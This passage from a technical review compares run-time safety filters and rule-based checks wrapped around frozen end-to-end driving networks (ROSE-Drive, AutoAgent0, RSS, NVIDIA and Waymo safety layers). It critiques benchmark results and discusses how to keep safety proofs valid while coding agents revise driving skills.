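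Both revisions are explicit conditions that an engineer can read and test. They count as program induction in the same loose sense as ADRD's revisions, because observed failures shaped the code. Huang and colleagues say the agents "assisted" with this work, so it is unclear how much of it the agents did.

The system went through three stages, each developed on a different set of simulated routes. Huang and colleagues reserved the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark for testing finished stages. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The frozen driving models are AutoMoT and SimLingo.

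| Version | Driving score, AutoMoT | Driving score, SimLingo | Route completed, AutoMoT | Route completed, SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 25 | 22 | 70% | 70% |
| Stage 1 | 36 | 36 | 71% | 73% |
| Stage 2 | 44 | 39 | 83% | 80% |
| Stage 3 | 52 | 47 | 91% | 84% |

The first increase comes from adding the whole system, including the vision-language model and the filter. Only the later increases, 16 points for AutoMoT and 11 for SimLingo, measure the effect of the revisions. Encouragingly, revisions made with AutoMoT also helped a different network on routes not used for development. SimLingo's first increase is harder to interpret because the network alone uses only cameras, while the full system also has a laser-based detector.

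A final score of 52 with 91% of the route completed means that the car still commits many infractions.

On routes excluded from development, the score rose from 87.16 to 98.43 on the newer version of the Bench2Drive benchmark and from 79.46 to 91.75 on Fail2Drive, which tests unusual situations. On the older version of Bench2Drive, it rose only from 97.63 to 97.91 because the network already drove those routes well.

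### Which parts of the driving suit a program

Huang and colleagues tested which components mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time on 62 routes from the older Bench2Drive. Together, 44 of the routes covered every type of interaction, and the other 18 were chosen because the network did poorly on them.

| Configuration | Score, all 62 routes | Routes completed successfully | Score, 44 types | Score, 18 hard routes |
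|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.77 | 60 | 99.67 | 100.00 |
| Immediate return of control to the network | 95.20 | 55 | 97.72 | 89.05 |
| Decision trees choose the tasks | 92.11 | 50 | 94.79 | 85.55 |
| Network with added perception and filter | 86.97 | 41 | 90.15 | 79.19 |
| Active skill controls every channel | 84.47 | 41 | 89.18 | 72.93 |
| Network alone | 83.72 | 39 | 87.78 | 73.81 |
| Rule-based planner in the network's place | 71.83 | 27 | 73.82 | 66.95 |

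The filter and the extra perception add only about three points to the network's score. Most of the improvement comes from skills that complete manoeuvres the network would have got wrong. But when an active skill controls every channel, with a rule-based planner supplying any missing path, the system scores about the same as the network alone. On these routes, the system seems to work best when the network supplies the path and programs handle timing, priority and completing manoeuvres the car has begun.

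The rule-based planner's low score is limited evidence about rules in general, because Huang and colleagues used one particular search over short curved segments, and it relied on imperfect perception. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that receives the true scene from the simulator, scores 97.02 on the full set of 220 routes.

The choice of routes also favours the full system. Besides the 18 hard ones, many of the 62 were probably development routes, which were available for revising the skills. The network alone failed on 23 of the 62, but on only 9 of the 138 held-out routes in the main evaluation. If it behaved similarly in both tests, at least 14 of the 62 were development routes. Each configuration was also run only once per route. The gap between the full system and the filter alone is too large to be explained by variation between runs, but the smaller differences might change with more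 runs.

The simulator also waits for the system to finish computing. With SimLingo, one control step in ten took 0.84 seconds or more on a fast graphics card, longer than the 0.6-second response time used in the system's distance check. A proof based on that response time would not apply to a car running this software on this hardware.

### AutoAgent0 and the cost of frequent vetoes

*AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also places programs around a frozen network, but its programs accept or reject whole trajectories instead of combining channels. Hand-written rules score each proposed trajectory for collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, lane keeping and progress. If none passes, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre from a library that includes braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle and reversing. A program calculates the path, and the same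 rules check it. If they reject it, the model receives the reason and can choose again, up to a total of three calls. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

The language model picks the manoeuvre and a program plans the path, but the model does not control the checks. In tests on Fail2Drive, Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time to a network called SparseDriveV2.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
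|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With rule checks and better scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, but with the true scene from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule checks alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes. A filter that can only brake will leave the car waiting behind a parked lorry until time runs out. Recovery manoeuvres solve much of this problem, but the car then has almost three times as many collisions as it does with braking alone. An engineer who proves that a filter prevents collisions should therefore also measure how often the car gets stuck.

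In a separate test with one run on each of 160 routes, a filter based on RSS reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% but raised the driving score slightly, from 66.7 to 69.5. This is a weak test of RSS as a safety guarantee, because a guarantee requires the filter's decision to be final, and here the car braked only if the braking plan also scored higher than the network's plan. In one run, the car hit animals crossing the road because the network's plan scored higher than the braking plan from RSS.

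Two groups, Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, tested the network BridgeDrive on the Fail2Drive benchmark. It completed 85.0% of routes alone, 90.3% with AutoAgent0, and 96.5% with ROSE-Drive. ROSE-Drive had an advantage because its developers used 68 of the benchmark's 200 routes to revise it. AutoAgent0 takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and a car in moving traffic may not have that long. Neither system comes with a proof that the complete vehicle is safe.

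### What companies put beside their networks

NVIDIA's announced designs are the closest to run-time assurance. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system paired with a parallel "classical safety stack". A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows a separate modular system and a set of safety guardrails. The car follows either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

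A description of NVIDIA's Halos software on SelfDrivingCars360 calls the guardrails, which include automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning, "deterministic, rule-based functions" designed to behave within defined bounds. This suggests that engineers wrote the rules, and NVIDIA does not describe any of them as induced from examples. NVIDIA calls the perception and planning software beside the end-to-end model "safety-certified". Certification usually covers how a company develops and tests software, so it is not a proof that the car avoids collisions.

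Waymo also checks its network's plans before the car follows them. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate onboard layer that "verifies" the trajectories from its generative model. "Verifies" probably means checking each trajectory as it arrives, not formally proving something about all of them. Waymo (2026) calls this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system", so at least part of the check is learned.

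Waymo presents the extra layer as a reason to trust its cars. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. His argument is also a criticism of Waymo's competitors, so it is not neutral. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* rejects the popular idea that Waymo still depends mainly on hand-written rules.

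Mobileye's RSS is also a hand-written rule set. Induction could help choose its constants from recorded driving, but nothing in the companies' descriptions suggests that induction has produced the rules in their cars.

### When the filter and the network make the same mistake

A filter can only react to objects that its own perception system detects. If the network and the filter each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If they use the same detector, that rate rises to once in 1,000, and the filter gives no protection against those misses.

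ROSE-Drive is close to the second case when it runs with AutoMoT, because the network and the skills both use features from the same trained camera and laser model. The filter also checks raw laser returns for obstacles, which gives it some independence. AutoAgent0 takes its scene information from a different network than SparseDriveV2 and compares camera and laser readings. Even so, giving it the true scene raised its success rate by another 6.9 points, so perception errors still caused many of the failures.

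NVIDIA's parallel system addresses this objection more directly, because Kani describes redundancy in sensing as well as in planning. Heavy rain or low sun could still affect both sets of sensors at once. The manufacturer has to measure how often this happens, because a proof about the filter can't establish it.

### Proving code that keeps changing

When coding agents revise a skill, any proof about the old version no longer applies. Rerunning the same tests is not enough, because a change that fixes the skill's behavior at one junction could break a property in situations the tests don't cover. König and colleagues' exhaustive searches could take hours or days even with only a few other cars on the road, so a team that revises its code every day could not run them on every version.

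Contracts could reduce the work. If engineers proved that the whole system is safe as long as every skill meets its contract, then after changing one skill they would only have to prove that the new version meets the same contract. The contract would have to state a safety property, such as always leaving enough room to stop. ROSE-Drive's contracts keep the same five parts from stage to stage, but the agents can change the conditions inside them, and they also revise the rules that coordinate the skills. Either change would require checking the larger proof again.

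A simpler solution is to base the guarantee entirely on a small filter with a verified fallback, and to keep the agents from editing it. The skills can then change every day without a new proof, since the filter treats their commands like the network's. A bad revision might make the car slow or leave it stuck behind a lorry, but could not make it break the proved condition. The engineers would need a new proof only when they changed the filter, the fallback or the assumptions about the vehicle and the road.
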